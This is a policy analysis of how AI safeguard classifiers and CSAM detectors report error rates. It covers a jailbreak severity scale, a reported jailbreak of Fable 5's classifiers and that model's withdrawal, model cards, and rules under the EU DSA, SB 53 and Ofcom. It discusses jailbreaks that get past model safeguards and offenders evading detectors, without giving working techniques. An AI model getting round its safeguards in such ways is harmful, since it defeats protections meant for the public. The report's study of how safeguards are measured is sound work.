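| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Output at expert level, or a major time-saving for experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many different attacks the same technique works for | A technique that works on many targets and types of flaw |
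| Ease of weaponisation | How much work lies between knowing the technique and a working attack | Little effort or skill with language models |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A technique that is already public |

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic may raise this level if it thinks the total understates the danger, for example when a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. Anthropic says weaker models could do everything that Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, so that finding would presumably be rated CJS-0.

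Anthropic illustrates the first measure with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. A model that finds it today provides no gain, since every scanner detects it. This baseline is sensible because a defender gains little from blocking what any attacker can already do. One drawback is that as the models available to everyone get better at hacking, the same jailbreak will score lower, though the harm an attacker could do with it may not have fallen.

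The scale could have helped in June by focusing the dispute on the capability gain, which the government or another laboratory could have tested. It does not replace an attack success rate, because a developer could report that every known jailbreak is CJS-1 without disclosing how many jailbreaks testers found or how hard they looked.

### What the documents could tell each party in June

The government could have known before it acted that Fable 5's safeguards were breakable. Anthropic disclosed the UK institute's jailbreak in the system card on the day of release, and wrote there that it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". A report of a successful bypass three days later was consistent with that forecast.

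Officials could not judge the report's importance from the card. Anthropic had built its attack tests from tasks that its older models could usually complete. This suited a test of the classifiers, because a failure would mean that the safeguards had worked and not that the model lacked the skill. But a success would not show that an attacker had gained anything new, since the older models could usually do the same tasks. Officials could not determine from the automated attacker's 5% or the 1,000 bounty hours whether the Amazon finding was an emergency.

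The Amazon researchers could see that they had got past a block, but neither they nor the critics had a published list they could use to tell whether the block protected against something dangerous or was part of the margin. Anthropic had warned at launch that its safeguards were stricter than ideal, but it was only after the withdrawal that it published the explanation its defence relied on, including its categories and its distinction between minor and harmful jailbreaks.

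How much customers could learn from the announcement depended on their field. A biology laboratory could learn that Fable 5 would be of little use to it, and a hospital might have guessed the same. A software company had less information, because the announcement described the cybersecurity classifiers as covering exploitation and offensive tasks, and the 5% figure gave no indication that ordinary programming might trigger them. No customer could have learned from the documents that a government order might remove the model overnight, so anyone who had built a product on Fable 5 alone had no service for 19 days.

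### Later figures

Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update reduced biology-related diversions by about 85% in the company's tests, and acknowledges that Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5. The 85% figure allows a rough estimate of the first classifier's precision. If the new classifier still catches what Anthropic wants to block, at most about 15% of the earlier diversions were requests that the company would still divert in August. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no recall figure, so readers can't tell whether some of the reduction came from harmful requests that the new classifier missed.

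Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, is much closer to what a deployer needs. A new section on coverage includes recall for harmful cybersecurity requests and separate block rates for finding vulnerabilities and for defensive coding. To measure the block rate for defensive coding, Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5. This is a false positive rate for a defined kind of work, which the June card lacked.

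The new results also have limits. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale on the recall test, so the test can no longer measure further improvement. Anthropic drew the sample for the vulnerability-finding test from traffic that its own monitoring probes had flagged, so the sample excludes any requests the probes missed. A language model also supplied the labels, and its mistakes would affect both kinds of error rate.

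The card also uses the severity measures. Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. This finding covers only the top level of the scale and is compatible with a jailbreak rated high.

These figures describe an older product, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents a newer model. The cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5 and 5.1 begin with a guardrail probe, which depends on the model it reads. If Fable 5.2 also uses a guardrail probe, that probe needs its own measurements.

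## Detectors of child sexual abuse material: wide use, few published error rates

Platforms that use classifiers to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) have had much less documentation than Anthropic's customers, who had a long system card. In April, François, Mitchell and colleagues wrote in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (2026) that it is an "open secret" that nobody can say how well the field's algorithms work. The first model card for a CSAM classifier came out on 16 November, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

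### Two ways to detect new images

Platforms find known CSAM by hash matching, in which software computes a fingerprint, or hash, of each uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of images that experts have verified. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, is the dominant tool. Hash matching can't detect new images, which are the most likely to show a child who is still being abused. People also use generative AI to make new CSAM. Platforms therefore add classifiers that estimate whether an unfamiliar image is abusive.

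François and colleagues describe two designs for these classifiers. A developer can train one directly on verified CSAM, with help from an organisation that may lawfully hold it, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main US reporting hotline, or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). A developer can also avoid training on illegal images by building a proxy system, which combines a nudity detector with an age estimator and flags images that appear to show a naked child.

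The two designs fail on different images. A proxy system can miss abuse if the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit, whereas a classifier trained on real CSAM can learn other signs. Like OpenAI's two-stage biology monitor, a proxy system misses whatever either of its parts misses. If its parts had 90% recall for nudity and 85% for age, and their mistakes were unrelated, it would catch about 77% of the relevant images. A proxy system may also be more likely to flag a parent's photo of a toddler in the bath, since the photo shows both nudity and a child.

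A buyer who knows a tool's design can choose a second tool to catch images the first one misses. Two proxy systems would probably miss many of the same images, so buying both would give a platform less extra protection than it expected. But François and colleagues report that a safety engineer comparing products typically can't find out which design a vendor uses.

### The case for model cards

François and colleagues count fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM. Two of them, Google's Content Safety API and Safer (from the US nonprofit Thorn), make up the overwhelming majority of the outside classifiers that platforms have disclosed in regulatory filings, congressional testimony and transparency reports. A weakness in either product could therefore affect many platforms at once.

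The article attributes the lack of documentation partly to this small market. Developers of general-purpose models compete for users, and good documentation helps them win trust. Vendors of CSAM classifiers have few buyers, who can't easily switch, and the first vendor to publish imperfect results has no competitor's figures to compare them with.

François and colleagues want vendors to report results separately for photographic and AI-generated CSAM, and to give error rates by skin tone, gender, age and region. They also want to know whether performance differs between video and still images, and how well the age estimator in a proxy system works for different groups. They argue that without these figures, safety teams set thresholds incorrectly, assign human reviewers to the wrong places or abandon the tools. Their evidence that organisations "routinely give up" on tools is their own experience,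 not a survey. That experience is considerable, since Vinay Rao formerly led Anthropic's safeguards team and Margaret Mitchell was the lead author of the original model card proposal.

They make the same case for text classifiers that look for grooming, in which an adult builds a child's trust in order to abuse them. A buyer needs to know whether the developer trained the classifier on real conversations or invented ones, and in which languages. A classifier trained only on English conversations could be almost useless to a platform whose users write in Polish.

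### What buyers can learn about Thorn's, Google's and OpenAI's classifiers

OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind* explains that Google's service gives each image or video a review priority, with a higher priority meaning a greater likelihood of abuse. A moderation team can use this to decide what to review first, but can't work out from the priority alone how many of the flagged images will be harmless or how much abuse will stay at the bottom of the queue.

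The company Hive offers a classifier developed with Thorn. Hive's *CSAM Detection* explains that the service converts each image into a list of numbers, permanently deletes the original and returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each class. The scores add up to 1, but they may be badly calibrated, like the guard-model scores that Liu and colleagues tested.

Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that other developers still did not publish model cards in late November, which made it impossible to know whether their classifiers performed better than OpenAI's. A vendor without a card may share test results in marketing material or privately with customers.

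OpenAI has described using Thorn's classifier to check content people upload to its products. In November it released its own image classifier, free to organisations it approves, together with the model card. NCMEC gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases for training and testing.

The most important result on the card is that the main detection signal caught 61.3% of the CSAM tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. At those rates, the classifier would miss 387 of every 1,000 abuse images tagged as showing Black people, and 97 to 155 of every 1,000 for the other groups. The operator of a platform with mostly Black users could badly underestimate how much abuse the classifier was missing if they saw only an overall recall figure.

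A shortage of training images, differences in image quality and errors in the racial labels could all contribute to the gap. The labels are estimates, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. They also caution that the figures predict unequal protection only if the test images resemble real ones.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives further results from OpenAI and three companies that tested the classifier early. They measure quite different things:

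| Tester | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48% fewer images flagged than with its existing tool, with about as much abuse found | Review workload at similar recall |
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision at a high threshold |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often the company acted on a flag |
| SafetyKit | The classifier found 90% of cases with sexualised drawings or animations of children | Recall on one kind of material |

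OpenAI also estimated that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse as before. This is the same finding as the 48% reduction in flags, since finding the same amount of abuse in 52 flags instead of 100 raises precision by a factor of 1.9. A platform planning its review team needs to know the actual precision, which could have risen from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%.

According to ROOST, the card also covers AI-generated images, reports weaker results for the youngest children, and states that OpenAI has not tested video. It explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision in real traffic. The card includes most of what François and colleagues had asked for in April.

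The praise comes from people with a stake in the card. François, Mitchell and Matias signed both the April appeal and the November article, and François is ROOST's founding president. OpenAI was one of four companies that formed ROOST, and its classifier works with Coop, ROOST's free review software. Still, a recall of 61.3% for one group is an unflattering figure to publish, and it gives other vendors something to compare themselves with.

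Coop puts some pressure on those vendors by displaying a model card for every outside tool that a platform connects and leaving fields empty where information is missing. A small platform can then see the gaps before it starts using the tool.

### False positives under EU Regulation 2021/1232

European law has addressed the same problem by regulating the platforms that use the detectors. Regulation 2021/1232 created a temporary exception to the ePrivacy Directive's protection of private communications. It let messaging services voluntarily scan for CSAM and grooming, and required them to report false positives. Digital Policy Alert's *Applicability of the Derogation from ePrivacy Directive* notes that providers also had to make the information in their reports available in a structured format.

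A false-positive rate depends on the denominator used to calculate it. Suppose a service scans 10 million images, of which 100 are CSAM. Its classifier catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless images, or about 10,000. The service could truthfully report an error rate of 0.1%, as a share of harmless images, or 99%, as a share of flags. Officials could compare two companies' rates only if both used the same denominator.

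Documentation should also report separate error rates for hash matching and classifiers. A service that finds most CSAM by matching known images could report a low combined error rate even if most of its classifier's flags were wrong.

Officials need to know both how many false positives scanning produces and how much abuse it misses to judge whether it is proportionate, meaning that its benefits justify the intrusion on privacy. In the example, the number of false positives would be the same if the classifier had caught 10 of the 100 abuse images instead of 90. The European Commission could use such reports to assess how often scanning exposed innocent people's messages, but not how much abuse it missed.

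The temporary exception to the ePrivacy Directive lapsed in 2026. The European Commission had proposed in December 2025 to extend it until April 2028. Parliament wanted to extend it only until August 2027, with tighter limits. Under Parliament's position, set out in *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, services could search for previously unidentified CSAM only in targeted cases, after a user, trusted reporter or authority had made a concrete report. That would have ruled out running a classifier on every message.

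Talks with the Council, which represents the member states, failed. Members of Parliament then rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. The exception ended on 3 April. The Council adopted a renewed regulation on 24 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted Regulation extending the ePrivacy derogation for child sexual abuse detection*. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* reports that the regulation restores the legal basis for voluntary scanning until 2028.

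François and colleagues argue that a lack of technical transparency halted several child safety programmes in the EU. Error rates were relevant to the dispute because Parliament wanted the measures to be proportionate and targeted. Better figures might not have changed the vote, though, because someone who objects in principle to scanning private messages would object to an accurate scanner too.

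### Whether disclosure helps offenders

An offender who knows where a detector fails may be able to avoid it. *Position*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), points out that offenders work together to get around safeguards, so this is a realistic concern.

François and colleagues answer by drawing on cybersecurity, where specialists broadly agree that secrecy alone is a poor defence because attackers find weaknesses for themselves. These specialists recommend defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that no single failure compromises the whole system. A platform might combine hash matching, a classifier, user reports and human review. A vendor that hides the classifier's weaknesses from its customers makes the other layers harder to plan, because the platform needs to know what the classifier misses.

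This reply is less convincing for a small platform with only one layer. If a vendor publishes a weakness, offenders may learn of it long before the platform can add another safeguard. The risk depends heavily on how specific the information is. An offender can't tell from an average recall whether a particular image will get through. The classifier caught about six images in ten even for the group with the worst result on OpenAI's card. A description of an alteration that reliably defeats the classifier would help an offender far more.

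### Testing on images that few people may hold

Vendors can also object that they have no lawful way to produce comparable results. Kale and colleagues explain that no standard test sets exist because access to the material is illegal. They summarise who may do what, mainly under US law:

| | Access CSAM | Train on CSAM | Generate CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No |
| AI developers and providers | Only in limited cases | Only in limited cases | No |
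| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Law enforcement agencies have the widest powers but may lack the money or technical skill to test classifiers. Building a large test set also requires people to label images that can cause them lasting trauma.

François and colleagues propose closed test servers. A trusted body such as NCMEC or the IWF would keep a verified set of images on a secure system and run classifiers that developers submit. Each developer would receive error rates by type of content, demographic group and origin, in a format suitable for a model card, but would never see the images. Medical researchers already use secure systems of this kind to analyse patient records.

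OpenAI's work with NCMEC shows that a developer can lawfully get detailed results. Other vendors haven't published results on the same images, so their classifiers can't be compared with OpenAI's. A shared server would also need images that none of the competing developers had used in training. If NCMEC tested classifiers on images like those it supplied to train OpenAI's, OpenAI's would have an advantage over one trained on the UK's Child Abuse Image Database. Combining collections from several countries would reduce this problem, but the law would have to allow it.

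Detectors are harder still to test on AI-generated CSAM. Hotlines are allowed to hold material that people report to them but not to generate examples, so their test sets will tend to lag behind the newest image generators. A result from a closed server would therefore need a date, and vendors would need to repeat the test.

The legal obstacle applies mainly to measuring recall. Measuring the false positive rate requires only harmless images, and a vendor can lawfully collect many of those, including beach photos, medical illustrations and adult pornography. Privacy law limits the use of children's photos but doesn't prevent all testing. A vendor that can't publish recall by group could still publish how often its classifier flags ordinary family pictures, which is the figure that matters most to a parent whose account a platform might suspend.

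Vendors can also publish the tests they have already run and describe the tests' flaws, as François and colleagues suggest. For a proxy system, they could publish separate results for nudity detection and age estimation, both of which can be tested without CSAM. A buyer could then see whether the age estimator is worse for some groups, though not how well the combined system works on real CSAM.

Outsiders have evaluated such tools before. The British government funded five prototypes for detecting CSAM in end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender and recipient can read a message, and asked REPHRAIN, a UK research centre on online harm and privacy, to assess them. The centre believes this was the first independent public evaluation of automated industry tools for protecting children online. Its criteria included performance, security, fairness, accountability and effects on human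 rights, and its report describes which measures each prototype had or lacked.

According to a summary by Safe Online, which funds child protection work, the centre found that existing detectors often did worse for victims from under-represented backgrounds, largely because the training data lacked diversity. OpenAI's result for images tagged as Black is consistent with this. The centre also found that there were no diverse test sets for comparing detectors. The researchers concluded that an evaluation has to fit the tool's purpose. A police investigator searching a seized computer can accept many more false alarms than a service that scans everyone's private messages.

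### What a vendor could keep private

Vendors can withhold some details from the public and still inform buyers. Free classifiers for new CSAM are already available only to organisations that the provider has approved. ROOST explains that applicants must be able to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. Vendors could share the withheld details with approved buyers in a confidential annex.

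| Information | Why a buyer needs it | Reasonable audience |
|---|---|---|
| Design: trained on CSAM or a proxy | To choose a second tool with different gaps | Public |
| Recall and false positive rate, with the size and make-up of the test | To estimate missed abuse and review workload | Public |
| Results by age, sex, skin tone and type of image | To find out which children the tool protects least | Public |
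| Error rates at many thresholds | To choose a threshold | Approved buyers, with a few thresholds public |
| Specific alterations that defeat the classifier | To add other safeguards | Approved buyers who can act on them |
| Images the classifier missed | Rarely needed | Hotlines and police |

Results by group are the hardest to decide whether to publish, because they show which victims the classifier is most likely to miss. There is still a good argument for publishing them, because regulators, researchers and parents are the people most likely to press a vendor to close the gap, and they cannot see a confidential annex. If the vendor disclosed a recall of 61.3% only to customers, each customer could quietly accept it.

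A platform can keep its operating threshold secret, because the threshold would help someone probing the system and other buyers don't need it. A vendor can also publish an attack success rate without publishing the attacks.

### ROOST's research on accuracy

On 10 November 2026, six days before OpenAI released its card, ROOST launched a research project on the accuracy of CSAM detection tools. Rebecca Portnoff, ROOST's first Scientific Fellow, leads the project, which will assess performance gaps in detecting CSAM and produce a practical guide to evaluating the tools. ROOST connects the project with the call in OpenAI's card for shared, independent benchmarking.

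The project's independence will need some explanation. Google and OpenAI helped form ROOST and supply CSAM classifiers, and Portnoff's 2026 paper with Kale lists Thorn as Portnoff's affiliation. Few people outside these organisations have the experience or legal access to do this work, so some connection may be unavoidable. Readers could trust the results more if a hotline ran the tests and ROOST published every product's results by name, including recall for each group of children. That would show whether Thorn's and Google's classifiers have the same racial gap as OpenAI's.

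## Laws that require disclosure about automated moderation and AI safeguards

ROOST can ask vendors for error rates but can't make them answer. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on how online services handle illegal and harmful content, does require platforms to publish how accurate their automated moderation is. The first reports in a standard format came out in early 2026, but their figures are hard to compare, mainly because the law doesn't define the measures precisely enough.

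### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 15(1)(e) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires "intermediary services", which include social networks and online marketplaces, to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation tools at least once a year. Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Article 42 requires services with more than 45 million users in the EU to report every six months and break the accuracy indicators down by each of the EU's 24 official languages.

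These duties fall on the platform that uses a classifier, so a company that only develops classifiers for others has nothing to publish under these articles. A small forum choosing a classifier could learn about it from a large platform's report only if the platform named the tool, and even then the reported error rates would depend on that platform's content and rules.

Neither article defines "accuracy" or "rate of error". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) partly fills this gap with a reporting template. Platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. On a second form, they describe how they calculated these numbers and what data they used. The false positive rate is only an example of optional information on this form. Platforms should also describe how errors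 vary between groups, such as demographic categories, but only "where possible".

The second form also requires a measure of exposure, such as the share of all views that went to prohibited content. This could help readers use a classifier's precision on one platform to estimate its precision on another, as in the earlier prevalence examples, although a share of views isn't the same as a share of posts.

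The template contains no formulas, and its instruction to report recall "for automatically removed content" is confusing. A platform can measure precision by having people review a sample of removed content, but it can't measure recall that way, because recall depends on how much harmful content the system left online. A platform that sampled only removed posts would find no missed harm and could report a recall of 100%.

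### Figures from the first standard reports

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the reports of eight large social media platforms for the second half of 2025. The first three columns of figures below are the platforms' own. The last is an estimate of what share of the tested items broke the rules. It follows from the other three if they all describe the same items:

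prevalence = (1 − accuracy) / ((1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | at most about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 63–86% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
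| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 95–98% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | about 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% | about 59% |

The platforms seem to have tested their systems on very different mixtures of content. Facebook's figures fit a sample of ordinary posts, almost all of them harmless, while TikTok's fit a sample in which nearly everything broke the rules, perhaps because TikTok drew it from content its system had already flagged. In such a sample, a program that flagged everything would have a precision of at least 95%. TikTok's figures also imply that its system wrongly flagged at least two in five of the few harmless items. That rate probably doesn't apply to ordinary videos, but a reader couldn't detect the problem from the three headline numbers alone.

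X's recall is much higher than Facebook's, possibly because Facebook set itself a harder and more realistic test. The study doesn't reproduce the platforms' definitions, so an official can't tell from its table whether that is the reason or X's system is better.

When violations are rare, a system can have high accuracy and still miss much of the harm. Facebook reported 100% accuracy after rounding, but its system missed almost half of the violations. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15%, which would normally mean catching 15 of every 10,000 violations. This is so low that YouTube may have defined recall unusually, for example by leaving out violations that software found and a person then confirmed. YouTube also entered ranges where this part of the template required averages, so its figures are less exact than they look.

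Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy, but these figures can't all be correct for the same set of decisions. A precision of 94% means 6% of its flags were wrong, so wrong flags made up at most 6% of all items. A recall of 95% means it missed 5% of violations, which is at most 5% of all items. Errors therefore total at most 11% of items, so accuracy must be at least 89%, or about 88% allowing for rounding. Snapchat may have calculated the figures on different samples, or one of them may be a mistake.

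Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check every report before publication, mainly to catch formatting errors. The same software could also catch figures like Snapchat's. The European Commission says the new format makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms, but a common format doesn't make accuracy figures comparable if each platform chooses its own test.

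The platforms also differ over what counts as automated. Under the DSA, they send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, separately from their summary reports. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but labelled no decisions in the database as fully automated. X labelled nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it had made them almost instantly. A platform that classifies a decision as made by a human can leave it out of the accuracy figures.

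### Results by language

The language breakdown is the closest the DSA comes to requiring subgroup error rates, and half of the platforms didn't provide it. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, LinkedIn 22 and X only seven. (The study is inconsistent about LinkedIn, which it elsewhere describes as reporting by country.)

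Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of its content and used the country as a substitute. This is understandable for an app built around pictures, but it can hide poor detection in the languages of the people the rule should protect. Suppose 95% of posts in a country are in the main language, where the system catches 90% of violations, and 5% are in a minority language, where it catches 30%. If violations are equally common in both, recall for the country is 87%, and a regulator who saw only that figure would not notice the problem in the minority language.

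Even a complete breakdown by official language doesn't cover Arabic, Turkish or Russian, which millions of people in the EU speak, or separate the dialects within a language. For example, the image filters that wrongly flagged Chicano English would have a single figure for all English.

### Why reversals on appeal are not an error rate

Before the template existed, the share of decisions reversed on appeal was one of the few signs of error that outsiders could see. Davy examines these reversals at Meta in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. In late 2024, Meta acted against 66.6 million pieces of content for nudity or sexual activity, roughly double the previous quarter's total. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. That suggests Meta was removing more innocent content, but it doesn't show how much, because many people never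 appeal and some groups appeal much less than others.

An invented example shows how far apart the numbers can be. A platform has a million posts, of which 10,000 break its rules. Its classifier removes 8,000 of those, along with 2,000 harmless posts. Users appeal 500 removals, and the platform restores 250 posts, all of them harmless.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 250 / 500 | 50% |
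| Reversals as a share of removals | 250 / 10,000 | 2.5% |
| Share of removals that were wrong | 2,000 / 10,000 | 20% |
| False positive rate | 2,000 / 990,000 | 0.2% |

A platform that called the 2.5% its "error rate" would leave out seven-eighths of its wrongful removals. Making appeals harder would lower the figure further without improving the classifier.

None of these rates measures how many harmful posts the platform missed, either. Appeals against removals don't reveal them, because they concern only posts the platform removed. In the example, 2,000 harmful posts stayed online, so recall was 80%. If the platform had missed 32,000, recall would have been 20%, but every percentage in the table would be the same.

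In 2019, a group of experts that Facebook had commissioned urged it to publish precision and recall and warned against using reversals as the only public measure of accuracy. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such figures. The objection has some force, since two reviewers can disagree about whether a joke is hateful. But as Davy points out, Facebook already used these measures internally. It could have published them along with how often its reviewers disagreed.

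Davy considers the accuracy figures published under Article 15(1)(e) so far "essentially meaningless" and doubts that the basic reports will improve. The template is better than this suggests, because it makes precision and recall compulsory for automated systems. Meta has also gone beyond Davy's description of it by introducing data on the precision of its enforcement worldwide in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Precision matters to users whose posts are wrongly deleted, but it can rise while the platform misses more harm. Davy is right that the missing definitions limit what anyone can learn from the figures. Davy suggests that the largest platforms could include error rates in the yearly risk assessments they already publish, or that researchers could request these platforms' internal figures under Article 40, which gives approved researchers access to data.

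### The model report in the EU Code of Practice

The DSA's accuracy duties apply to platforms. The relevant EU law for developers of the most capable AI models is the AI Act, and they can show that they comply with it by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). The code's Safety and Security chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk" and requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.

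A developer that signs this chapter must submit a Safety and Security Model Report for each such model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the developer must explain how it assessed the risks, which safeguards it uses, what their limits are, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The code lists filters on a model's inputs and outputs as examples of safeguards, so it covers the classifiers around ChatGPT and Claude.

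The code also comes closer than the DSA to requiring attack tests. If a developer's case for releasing a model depends on a safeguard, the developer must test how well the safeguard withstands adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. But the code doesn't specify an attack success rate, a number of attempts or how skilled the testers should be. Anthropic's bounty hours and OpenAI's before-and-after test on one attack could both count as evidence, although readers can't compare them.

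Most of this information stays with the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal commercial secrets. A hospital that builds a service on one of these models has no right to the full report. As with OpenAI's monitors, the need for secrecy justifies withholding working attacks more than it justifies withholding average error rates.

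The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. A developer that doesn't sign the code must still comply with the Act, but can choose another way to show that it does.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, defined roughly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage.

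When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and states how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. Unlike the EU model report, it is public, so customers can read it before they build on the model. The company may withhold details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it left out and why.

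SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish performance figures for any safeguard. A company could describe its classifiers, state that outside experts had tested them and report its overall conclusion without giving recall or an attack success rate. It would also have no duty to report false alarms, because wrongly blocking harmless requests, such as a biology student's homework questions, isn't a catastrophic risk. The law may help mainly by making published claims more trustworthy, since it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

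SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Officials could learn about serious failures from these reports, which go only to the state. But a list of incidents, like a list of appeals, doesn't show how many attempts were made or how many succeeded unnoticed.

### Ofcom's accuracy requirements

Britain is preparing rules for classifiers that look for new CSAM. On 16 November 2026, the government laid before Parliament a new code of practice that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had drafted under the Online Safety Act 2023. The minister responsible, Murray (2026), explained in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* that the code recommends certain services use "proactive technology" to find abuse images that nobody has identified before.

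Ofcom's code isn't in force yet. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the code. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) gives February 2027 as the expected date and reports that the detection rule covers only content users share publicly.

Murray's statement doesn't mention an accuracy threshold or a duty to publish error rates. Ofcom's 2025 consultation had proposed some conditions on accuracy. Platforms would first assess whether a suitable tool existed, whether they could technically use it and whether it met Ofcom's "proactive technology criteria", according to Open Rights Group's *Ofcom File Scanning* (2025). They would also have to assess tools they already used.

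Those proposed criteria were qualitative. Smith (2025), in *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, noted that they described a process for evaluating and configuring a tool but set no concrete parameters for its performance. Smith's concern is partly legal, since human rights law requires rules that restrict free expression to be clear and certain. It is also practical, because two platforms could follow the same process with the same classifier, choose very different thresholds, and both claim to meet the criteria.

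A single fixed threshold wouldn't suit every platform, because false alarms do more harm where no human reviews the flags. Ofcom could let each platform choose its own threshold and require it to report the recall and false positive rate at that threshold.

Under a separate scheme in the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can order a service to use accredited technology against terrorist content or child sexual abuse. The government must first publish minimum standards of accuracy, and Ofcom or another body it appoints will then accredit tools that meet them (Ofcom, 2025). Digital Policy Alert dates Ofcom's advice on the standards to 8 May 2026 and lists the matter as still under deliberation.

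A platform buying an accredited CSAM classifier would know that the tool had passed, which is more than most buyers know today, but not necessarily by how much. If the minimum recall were 80%, a tool that caught 81% of abuse images and one that caught 95% would both qualify, though the first would miss almost four times as many. A classifier could also meet a minimum for average recall while performing badly for one group of children. The standards would need a minimum for each group, or the accrediting body would need to publish the results.

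### Which measures the rules require

| Rule | Who receives the information | Number required for a safeguard? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Public | Yes: accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation | In force; template in use since July 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice model report | AI Office, with a summary for the public in some cases | No fixed measure | In use by signatories; voluntary |
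| SB 53 | Public; incident reports go to the state | No | In effect since January 2026 |
| Ofcom's code on proactive technology | No public error report announced | None in the 2025 proposals or the November statement | Before Parliament |
| UK minimum standards of accuracy | The accrediting body | Not settled | Under deliberation |

None of the rules in force requires reporting an attack success rate. The EU code requires attack tests in some cases but lets the developer choose the measure, and the DSA template doesn't distinguish deliberate evasion from ordinary violations. A platform could report high recall on ordinary spam and say nothing about spammers who misspell words to get past its filter.

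None of these laws requires disclosure about calibration. The DSA template requires platforms to describe in words the settings they choose for their automated tools, which might include thresholds, but it doesn't require evidence that the scores are calibrated.

The only firm requirement to report subgroup error is the DSA's breakdown by official language, which applies only to the largest services. Reporting differences between demographic groups is optional in practice, because a platform can say that it wasn't possible to measure them. If a large platform in the EU used OpenAI's CSAM classifier, it could report one recall figure per language without disclosing that the classifier catches far less abuse of Black children.

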